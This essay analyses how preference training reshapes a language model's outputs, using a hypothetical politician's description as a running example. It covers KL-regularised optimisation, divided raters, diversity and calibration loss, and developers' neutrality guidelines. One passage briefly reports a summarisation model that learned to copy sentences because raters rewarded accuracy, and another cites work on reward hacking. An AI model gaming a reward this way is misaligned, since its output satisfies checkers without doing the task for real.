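If developers trained the model only to earn as much reward as possible, the best it could do would be to print the highest-scoring continuation every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base model. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the base model gives to continuation $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability after training. The training then tries to maximise

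$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the base model, so a small $\beta$ gives the raters' preferences more weight.

If raters prefer the neutral description 95% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the neutral description has a reward of 2.94 and its two rivals have 0. A model that stays at 45/45/10 has an average reward of 0.29 and no penalty, so its score is 0.29. A model that always prints the neutral description has a reward of 2.94 and a penalty of 2.30, so its score is 0.64. A model that prints it 68% of the time, and each rival 16% of the time, has an average reward of 2.00 and a penalty of 0.97, which gives the highest possible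 score, 1.03.

To find the best distribution in general, consider moving a sliver of probability from one continuation to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so an extra sliver must be worth the same amount $c$ wherever it goes. Differentiating the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives that value:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

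$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each continuation's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation more formally. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the optimum is unique. Any distribution's score equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the distribution in the formula, so every other distribution scores lower.

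For Frump at $\beta = 1$, the factor equals the raters' odds. If raters prefer the neutral description 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 and the factor is 19. The three continuations then have weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.9, so the neutral share is 1.9/2.8, or 68%. The table gives that share for other preference rates and values of $\beta$.

| Raters prefer neutral to each rival | Reward gap | Neutral share, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
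|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 25% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. This fits the example well, since a continuation that was rare to begin with needs stronger evidence in its favour. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, put the point in terms of log-odds:

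$$\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

The praise starts out 4.5 times as likely as the neutral description. At $\beta = 1$, the neutral description becomes more likely only if raters prefer it more than 82% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, 54% is enough. The same mild preference can therefore leave the model almost unchanged or change its usual answer, depending on $\beta$, which is unrelated to the raters.

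DPO aims at the same distribution without fitting a separate reward model.

In an early demonstration at OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a version of GPT-2 continued excerpts from novels. Raters picked the best of four continuations, favoring "positive and happy" text in one experiment and vivid description in another. Raters preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 such picks to the untrained model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter. The untrained model had someone ask "Hello, can I help you?", while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

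An instruction to favour neutral text enters training in the same way as an instruction to favour happy text. Ziegler and colleagues also found that raters can reward something nobody asked for. In a summarization task, they told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on another, probably because copying is an easy way to be accurate and is easy for a hurried rater to check. Raters checking for neutrality could end up rewarding stock phrases for much the same reason.

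### When the raters disagree about Frump

The formula shifts probability only where rewards differ. Suppose the raters get no instructions, and half of them admire Frump and rank the praise first, the neutral description second and the insult last, while the other half are critics with the opposite ranking. The raters then split evenly on every pair. For example, when they compare the praise with the neutral description, the admirers pick the praise and the critics pick the neutral description. All three rewards are therefore equal, and the shares stay at 45/45/10 for any value of $\beta$.

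So in this model, raters who are as divided as the public do not by themselves produce a moderate answer. An instruction can break the tie, and its effect depends on how many raters follow it. If 10% always pick the neutral description and the rest remain evenly divided, the neutral description wins 10% + 45% = 55% of its comparisons. If half follow the instruction, it wins 75%, and if 90% do, it wins 95%. These are the rates in the table.

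A small imbalance among the raters can also break the tie, but with a worse result. Suppose 60% of the raters admire Frump and 40% are critics, there is no instruction, and they compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards then put the praise 0.27 above the neutral description and the insult 0.27 below it. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the praise rises from 45% to 57%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 98% even though 40% of the raters are critics, and the probability of the neutral description falls to about 1%.

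Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how much a divided pool of raters protects the minority view. Their questions concerned everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as individual choice and duty to the group. They trained Llama-3.1 towards one side with RLHF, using simulated raters who favoured that side on 100%, 75% or 55% of the training questions. They then counted how often that side's answer was more likely on new questions. The figure was 50% before training because they averaged over runs in both directions.

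| Raters for and against the trained side | After training, weak pressure (β = 0.2) | After training, strong pressure (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75 / 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 / 45 | 47% | 70% |

Under strong pressure, dissent in a quarter of the judgments made no difference, because the reward model generalised the majority's view to nearly all questions. Each question had only one comparison, so the dissent was scattered across questions. With a 55/45 split, the reward models scored the majority's answer higher on only about two thirds of the new questions, and usually by a tiny margin. That share is close to the 70% in the table, as expected if strong pressure turns even a tiny margin into a firm choice.

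In most of these RLHF runs, the trained model put less than 40% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the figures measure which letter was likelier, not what a user would normally have seen. But answers in the model's own words also moved further towards the trained side as the pressure increased, at least when the raters were unanimous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed the general case of pooling such raters' judgments. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not available to the reward model, such as whether the rater is an admirer or a critic. They prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the rewards rank the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each alternative by how often it beats the others on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the rule as favouring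 consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, so it would seem to rank "a well-known politician" highly.

Which continuation gets the highest reward can depend on raters' second choices. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five voters and three colours that carries over to Frump. Three raters are critics and rank the insult first, the neutral description second and the praise last. The other two like Frump but dislike gushing, so they rank the neutral description first, the praise second and the insult last. Across all the raters' pairwise comparisons, the neutral description wins seven, the insult six and the praise two. The neutral description therefore gets the highest reward, even though three of the five raters prefer the insult to everything else. If the two admirers ranked the praise first and the neutral description second, the insult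 would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three critics pretend to like the neutral description least, the insult wins six comparisons, the praise five and the neutral description four. A rater with strong feelings about Frump can therefore help the insult more by marking down the neutral description than by judging honestly.

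A single reward per continuation also hides disagreement about contested entities. If half the raters love a continuation that praises the entity and half loathe it, it can get the same reward as one that leaves everyone indifferent. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a spread of possible scores for each continuation instead, which preserves the disagreement. On a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, their method detected that the two groups were applying different standards. In the Frump case, a developer could use a wide spread as a sign that the prompt is contested, and treat it differently from one on which nobody has a preference.

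Raters may also share a preference unrelated to Frump. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), citing earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that raters tend to favour responses that are already likely under the base model, even when choosing between equally correct ones. If the reward contains a term $a \log \pi_0(y)$, where $a$ is the strength of this preference, the formula raises the base probability to the power $1 + a/\beta$. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature over whole continuations, so it favours the neutral description if that is the most common single phrase and can suppress it otherwise.

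Dierking and colleagues propose that developers choose in advance how often each perspective should appear on contested prompts, rather than let a vote decide, and add a second penalty for departing from that target. They prove that this changes only the share each perspective gets, and that the relative probabilities of the wordings within each perspective stay the same as under ordinary RLHF. In two preliminary tests, the mix of perspectives moved closer to the target. Someone still has to choose the target, and for Frump, people would argue about whether it should be 50/50/0 or 0/0/100.

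### More text, or nothing but raters

The formula makes it possible to check both of Shanahan's redescriptions, the enlarged corpus and the random generator that learns language from approval alone.

Suppose the original corpus has 100 sentences about Frump, split 45/45/10, where the 10 are neutral. Adding 180 neutral sentences makes 190 of 280 neutral, or 68%. Training produces the same share at $\beta = 1$ when raters prefer the neutral description 95% of the time. Matching the 75% case takes 20 added sentences, and matching the 55% case takes about two. At $\beta = 0.5$, matching the 95% case takes 3,600. For one prompt, then, it is exact to describe the training as adding text to the corpus, because some amount of added text would produce the same shares as the formula.

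How much the corpus must be enlarged depends on how likely the neutral description has to become. In the example, 36 extra sentences would make it the most likely of the three, and 81 would give it a majority. To make it nearly certain, the added sentences would have to far outnumber the original ones.

The equivalence also holds only for the resulting distribution. Shanahan imagines raters or users writing the added text, whereas in RLHF they mostly judge text the model has written. A developer who actually added 180 neutral sentences about Frump would have no guarantee that the model would treat other politicians as a model trained on comparisons would, because the formula covers only one prompt at a time and the effect on other prompts depends on how each kind of training generalises.

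The formula also supports the second redescription. A random generator gives every string the same probability, so after training the probability of a string is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Setting the reward to $\beta \log q(y)$ therefore produces any chosen distribution $q$ that gives every string some probability, including the distribution that a base model learns from its corpus.

Shanahan uses the thought experiment to show that we cannot tell from the finished probabilities whether text or rater approval produced them. He says the nature of the final product matters most.

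Actual raters would produce an ordinary base model only if they approved of text in proportion to how often people write it. At $\beta = 1$, they would have to pick the insult over the neutral description 82% of the time, because the corpus contains 45 insults for every 10 neutral descriptions. Raters who favour polite or neutral answers would produce a different model, which might be fluent but would hardly ever generate the insult.

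The time needed is also an obstacle. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so a generator picking tokens at random would produce a given three-token phrase about once in 127 trillion attempts. Li and Liu similarly point out that ordinary language models give almost every string a probability above zero, but that training depends on whether a string turns up within a realistic number of samples.

The limit case also implies, though Shanahan doesn't say so, that starting as a model of human text doesn't limit how far raters can change a model. If their approval can turn random strings into language, it can also turn language into almost anything else.

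### How slight is the skew?

Reweighting can produce practically any distribution, so Shanahan's description of the tuned model as a "slightly skewed" model of human language is accurate only if the skew is small.

The formula partly supports him. Continuations with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the praise and the insult are still as likely as each other after raters have promoted the neutral description. On prompts where raters have no preference, the probabilities don't change, so "Twinkle twinkle" should still lead to "little star". Averaged over everything people write, the skew may well be small even if it is large for prompts about Boris Frump.

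But the skew can be large where raters do have preferences. At $\beta = 0.5$, a 95% preference multiplies the weight of the neutral description by 361. Repeated training also increases the skew. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training, each using the previous round's result as its base model, have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the example, one round at $\beta = 1$ raises the neutral description from 10% to 68%, and a second raises it to 98%.

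Actual training also falls short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with an artificial reward, for which they could calculate the best possible result. After the usual amount of training their model was still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. Dymetman argues that a low $\beta$ causes a worse failure. He considers a reward that is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula keeps all the acceptable outputs in their original proportions. If raters were equally happy with "a well-known politician" and "a former minister", the model should keep using both. But a neural network may be unable to represent that distribution, and it can easily learn to repeat one acceptable output instead.

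His toy example uses 27 possible strings, nine of them acceptable, and a model that conditions only on the previous token. At $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model put 97% of its probability on a single string, although other models with the same limit came much closer to the ideal. A larger model that could represent the ideal exactly also collapsed when training started from the base model and $\beta$ was low.

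Large models lose variety in post-training, but raters are responsible for only part of the loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. They traced the versions leading to two finished models: Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

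| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Remaining | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity in both Instruct and Think. Karouzos and colleagues link the larger loss in Think to its fine-tuning data, which came from only two other models. DPO, the stage that uses preferences, removed 23% of the original diversity from Instruct and very little from Think, which had little diversity left by then. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program can check, so we can learn little about raters from it. When the developers applied that kind of training directly to the base model, the model kept 93% of its diversity.

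Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which are good to lose, but that doesn't justify the loss on contested subjects. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity in meaning. Its answers to the same prompt still contradicted one another fairly often, while Instruct's mostly no longer did.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives a similar breakdown for the older OLMo 2, measuring how far a model's repeated draws fall from a target distribution. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Preference training with DPO increased the distance about as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

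Fine-tuning does not always lead to collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the human text they should resemble, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to that of the human text whether it starts too high or too low. The outcome depends on the model and the data. But the paper also cites evidence that RLHF, a form of preference optimization, reduces the variety of summaries.

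A second kind of evidence concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. When the chat format was also used, the increase in error was 15.8%. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased.

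The reweighting formula suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a base model assigns an answer 70% probability and is right 70% of the time on such questions. Raters who can't check the facts prefer that answer, as the more plausible one, 95% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model assigns it 98% probability, but it is still right 70% of the time because the raters' approval added no information about the world. The Frump prompt has no right answer, but there is a comparable loss, since after training a 68% share for the neutral description no longer estimates how often people describe Frump that way.

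These studies compare whole post-training pipelines, so they can't show how much of the harm to calibration comes from raters. But they are evidence that "slightly" is the wrong word for the dialogue agents people use. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects more broadly to describing fine-tuning as a thin filter over a neutral core. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and the base model was never neutral.

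Training can even make it hard to get the opposite view from a model on request. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 towards one side of each value question with supervised examples, then told it to answer according to one side or the other. The share of new multiple-choice questions on which it followed both instructions fell from 88% before training to 0.9% afterwards. The ability declined less in free-text answers, where the model still leaned towards the opposite side on average when told to argue for it, though less strongly than before. RLHF also weakened this ability, and in free text the decline depended more on the length of training than on $\beta$.

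The loss was reversible. When the researchers trained the model only to recognise which answer expressed which value, it again followed both instructions on 95% of questions, and on most questions it kept the side it had learned to favour. The model had evidently retained the minority view, though that view had become hard to elicit.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found something similar in GPT-4o. When asked to pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model picked A in all 200 attempts, but when asked to describe the same distribution in a single answer, it gave 70% and 30%. On 100 survey questions, asking the model directly how Americans' answers were distributed produced less than half the error of having it play 100 individual respondents. A dialogue agent that calls Boris Frump "a well-known politician" every time may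 therefore still be able to report, if asked, that half the country loves him and half hates him.

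## What raters are told to count as neutral

People call an answer neutral for several different reasons, and an answer about Boris Frump can meet one standard while failing another. The calculations so far have treated a neutrality instruction as a single standard that raters either follow or ignore, which does no harm when the only choices are a compliment, an insult and "a well-known politician".

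| What makes an answer neutral | What that gives for Frump |
|---|---|
| It declines to answer | "I'd rather not describe individual politicians." |
| It describes without evaluating | "A well-known politician." |
| It presents each side | "A politician whose supporters credit him with saving the shipyards and whose critics blame him for the debt." |
| The model treats mirrored requests alike | A rousing speech in his favour for a user who asks for one, and an equally rousing speech against him for a user who asks for that |
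| Opposed groups approve of it equally | Whichever answer his admirers and his critics like equally well, and as much as possible |
| It is civil | "A national treasure." |

A rater can recognise a refusal, a bare description, a two-sided answer or a polite one just by reading it. Checking for mirrored treatment takes answers to two different prompts, but in preference training a rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt. A rater who sees only the speech praising Frump can't tell whether the model would have written an equally good one against him. No single rater can check for equal approval, because nobody belongs to both groups.

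If the instruction doesn't say which kind of neutrality the developer wants, the model's earlier training settles it. Suppose raters are told to favour answers that take no side, and they are equally happy with a refusal, a bare description and a two-sided answer. The three then get equal rewards, so under the reweighting formula they keep the relative probabilities they had before preference training. If supervised fine-tuning had already made the model prone to refuse, it would still mostly refuse.

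### Why civility is not enough

The last row of the table differs from the others because a compliment is civil but plainly takes a side. Raters could still easily enforce civility instead of neutrality, since crude wording is the easiest fault to spot.

Suppose the insult is the crude one that Shanahan had in mind, and the raters' only rule is to reject crude wording. They pick either the praise or the neutral description over the insult 95% of the time, and choose at random between the praise and the neutral description. At $\beta = 1$, the insult's weight falls from 0.45 to 0.45/19, or about 0.024, while the praise stays at 0.45 and the neutral description at 0.10. After rescaling, the model gives the praise 78% of the time, the neutral description 17% and the insult 4%.

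The developers started with a model that praised and insulted Frump equally often, and now have one that praises him 19 times as often as it insults him, even though no rater preferred Frump. Training harder doesn't fix this. At $\beta = 0.5$ the insult almost disappears, but the praise is still 4.5 times as likely as the neutral description, because the raters never preferred one to the other.

The tilt arises because the hostile text about Frump is cruder than the friendly text. If half of the insults were polite, such as "a national disgrace", the result would be 57% praise, 30% insults (crude and polite combined) and 13% neutral. Text about most politicians probably differs in the same way, since people seldom use obscenities to express admiration. A rule against crudeness would then tilt the model's completions toward praise for whichever politician the prompt named.

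### The instructions that developers have published

OpenAI's February 2023 blog post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* came with part of the guidelines the company gave its human reviewers. The guidelines told reviewers to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" and not to favour any political group. OpenAI described any biases that emerged regardless as "bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions about controversial figures, which would cover Frump.

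A refusal, a bare description and a two-sided answer all avoid taking a position, so the instruction to avoid one isn't enough to determine which is preferred, but OpenAI's later texts are. Since May 2024 the company has published a Model Spec, a long document that instructs the model itself. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, its early defaults included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules including "No topic is off limits" and one about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

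The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines objectivity differently for different questions. The model should follow the evidence when asked whether the Earth is flat. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should clearly say genocide is wrong when asked whether it is justified. The model also shouldn't hedge where no serious opposing view exists, so the approved answer to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports is an immediate yes.

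OpenAI does not count refusal as neutral. It calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" because, in its view, silence implicitly endorses the status quo. When a topic has several sides, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing someone, give the strongest arguments for each position, and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how well the evidence supports it. The sides may therefore get unequal space. If nine in ten people detested Frump, for example, his critics' views would take up most of the answer under this rule.

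These rules are defaults. A user who asks for an argument that Frump is a disgrace should normally get one. A developer who builds a product on the model can also set its viewpoint in advance. In one approved example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model's reply to a user is that affirmative action is inherently contradictory. OpenAI concedes that this user may not know about the developer's instruction.

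The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. The approach to contested questions seems to have stayed the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI admits, as it did in 2025, that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

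Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "even-handedness". Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) includes several character traits, written in the first person as Claude, that the company has used in training since early 2024. In one, Claude aims to answer in a way that would not let a reader label it conservative or liberal. Under another, Claude should provide information or discuss different perspectives, without expressing personal opinions, on topics such as political parties, abortion and gun control.

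The same post lists behaviours that Anthropic wants from Claude on its own platforms. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request. This is in slight tension with another listed trait, that Claude does not generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Claude should write a persuasive speech for Frump under the first trait, but whether the second forbids it depends on how a rater reads "unduly".

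### Who applies them

In 2023, according to OpenAI's account, human raters reviewed and rated possible outputs for a range of example inputs and met OpenAI's staff weekly to discuss questions about the guidance. OpenAI was already looking at methods that use written rules and other models for part of this work.

In Anthropic's character training, reinforcement learning rewards Claude for responses closer to the listed traits. The company doesn't say in its post who or what judges the closeness, but it does say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced human raters in its evaluation. The evaluation uses the mirrored-requests standard. A model gets two requests on the same topic from opposed political perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy, and the grader checks whether the model engaged with both equally well. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and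 a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader separately records refusals and whether the model acknowledged opposing views.

Automated graders apply such a standard more consistently than people do. When grading the same pairs of answers for even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

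Consistency matters because noisy ratings weaken the reward. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, and language models are more likely than people to share mistakes because they learned from overlapping text and often from one another's output. If both graders took "undocumented" to be the plain word for a group of immigrants and "illegal" to be the loaded one, or the reverse, they would agree perfectly, and someone would have to ask the public to find out that half of it disagreed.

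### Asking both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, did this on a large scale. Drawing on research about mediation, they say the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust. They therefore count an answer as neutral if people on opposite sides of an issue approve of it as much as possible and to the same degree.

Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval of answer $y$ from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that survive make up the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

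$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Some invented scores for Frump show why both steps matter.

| Answer | Admirers | Critics | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| "A well-known politician" | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Each side's case | 0.66 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Praise | 0.85 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Insult | 0.10 | 0.80 | Yes |

The refusal and the bare description show no gap between the two groups, but both groups prefer the two-sided answer, so it ranks first despite its small gap. By this standard, the answer Shanahan expects from a model with neutral raters may not be the neutral one.

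Stray and colleagues picked 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They gathered ten questions on each issue, nearly all from real Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Each question got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one that condensed the two into paragraphs of equal length.

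The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They said how far they agreed with seven statements: that they approved of the answer, that it was fair, that it was biased against their view, that it included their view, that it summarised the issue well, that they could trust this AI, and that they would use it again. This produced 208,152 ratings. The scores below are for "I approve of this AI response", averaged over all 20 issues.

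| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
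| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On each of the 20 issues, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. These scores are average ratings, not shares of people. "Neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so 0.60 is mild approval. Each score also pools the answers to ten questions, so some questions may not have had an answer both sides liked.

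Still, the result is encouraging. Average approval fell only slightly when participants got a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side, from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. Their agreement that the answer was fair hardly changed. But approval fell by large amounts on some topics, including 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

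Grok's default answers had almost as small a gap as the balanced ones, but were on the frontier for only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. Grok's gap was near zero partly because its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and the two leans cancelled out in the average. The other four models' default answers pleased liberals more on average, though not on every issue.

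The participants' own positions varied similarly. Most took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right division. A panel with equal numbers of liberal and conservative raters may therefore still be lopsided on a particular issue.

The written feedback supports the worry about civility. A language model classified the comments of participants who liked an answer, and found praise for its respectful, neutral tone in 78% of cases for one-sided answers, 88% for balanced answers and 75% for default answers. Readers who like a partisan text evidently praise its calm tone nearly as often as readers who like an even-handed one.

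The study's 20 issues were policy questions, not people, and were chosen because opinions about them depend on values. Applying the method to Frump would require a survey question that sorts people into admirers and critics. That question would be easy to write, but opinions about a politician involve more disputed facts than opinions about the death penalty do.

Equal approval gives a small minority as much say as a large majority, whereas OpenAI's 2025 rule gives more space to widely held views. If nine in ten people detest Frump, the two standards call for different answers. Another objection, from legal scholarship on equality, is that treating a powerful and a powerless group identically preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful group is often smaller, so equal weight helps it. They add that favouring either side would drive the other to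 a different source, and that people disagree about who has the power. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

### Approval and accuracy

People can approve of a false answer, so a high score is good evidence that both sides will trust an answer but weak evidence that it deserves their trust. None of the seven statements asked whether the answer was accurate. The closest asked whether it summarised the issue well, which depends largely on whether the reader recognised the debate. Adding a statement about accuracy might not have helped much, because the seven ratings rose and fell together. Earlier research on news also found that readers' judgments of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty all behave like measures of one underlying attitude, so readers who like an article tend to call it accurate.

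Stray and colleagues still expect their standard to push answers towards the facts. If an answer misled readers in Frump's favour, his critics would notice and mark it down, and his admirers would do the same if it misled readers against him. They cite evidence that partisan motives help crowds check facts, but leave the effect on AI answers to future research.

The mechanism works only if at least one side knows the truth and cares about it. If Frump's critics and admirers all believe that he once worked as a miner, and he never did, the error won't lower either group's approval of the answer. Nor will a made-up statistic that nobody has time to check, and people taking a paid survey of about 12 minutes have little time. Developers who reward approval would still have to test for accuracy separately.

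### A conviction, a territory and a terrorist list

Suppose a court has convicted Frump of fraud. The completion "a convicted fraudster" is then true and contains no opinion, but it could end his career. "A well-known politician" is also true, and leaves out what many readers would most want to know.

The instruction to describe without evaluating permits both. The October 2025 Spec counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering the user, so a rater has to decide whether the conviction is relevant, which depends on the question. If somebody asks about Frump's trial, an answer that he is a well-known politician is mild and true but useless. OpenAI gives an example of this fault in which a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre. One of the rejected answers describes a historic public space in the heart of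 Beijing, which OpenAI says evades the point of the question.

Presenting each side doesn't settle what counts as neutral either. Frump's admirers may say that the trial was political, but giving that claim equal space would suggest that the evidence is evenly divided when it may not be. OpenAI's approved answer to a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader is a better model. It states at the outset that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, then makes the argument, starting with industrialisation. Following that example, even a speech praising Frump could mention the conviction.

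Equal approval does worst here. Suppose an answer that mentions the conviction scores 0.40 with admirers and 0.75 with critics, and one that omits it scores 0.65 and 0.60. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the omission ranks higher because its gap is smaller. Critics could prevent this by scoring the omission much lower, but only if they knew about the conviction. Mirrored treatment is more useful. If the model mentions the convictions of Frump's rivals in answers of the same kind, it should mention his, but if his rivals have none, there is no comparison to make.

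A prompt about a disputed territory can itself favor one side. Britain governs the Falkland Islands, and Argentina claims them under the name Islas Malvinas, so a prompt that begins "The Falkland Islands are a" uses Britain's name for them. The completion "British overseas territory" describes who governs the islands but omits the dispute. A completion that identifies who governs them and who claims them would satisfy most people who want a bare description, and it could also include both names for the islands.

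It is harder to decide whose approval counts. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule for finding the sides of an issue: if an answer has room for $k$ positions and the population is $n$, any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people is entitled to representation. The rule doesn't specify which population to use. Britain has about 69 million people and Argentina about 46 million. If the population is both countries combined and there is room for two positions, a group needs more than 57 million members, so Argentina isn't guaranteed representation. With three positions, the threshold falls to about 38 million and Argentina qualifies. The few thousand people who live on the Falkland Islands are too few to qualify unless they alone are the population, in which case the Argentine view may be left out.

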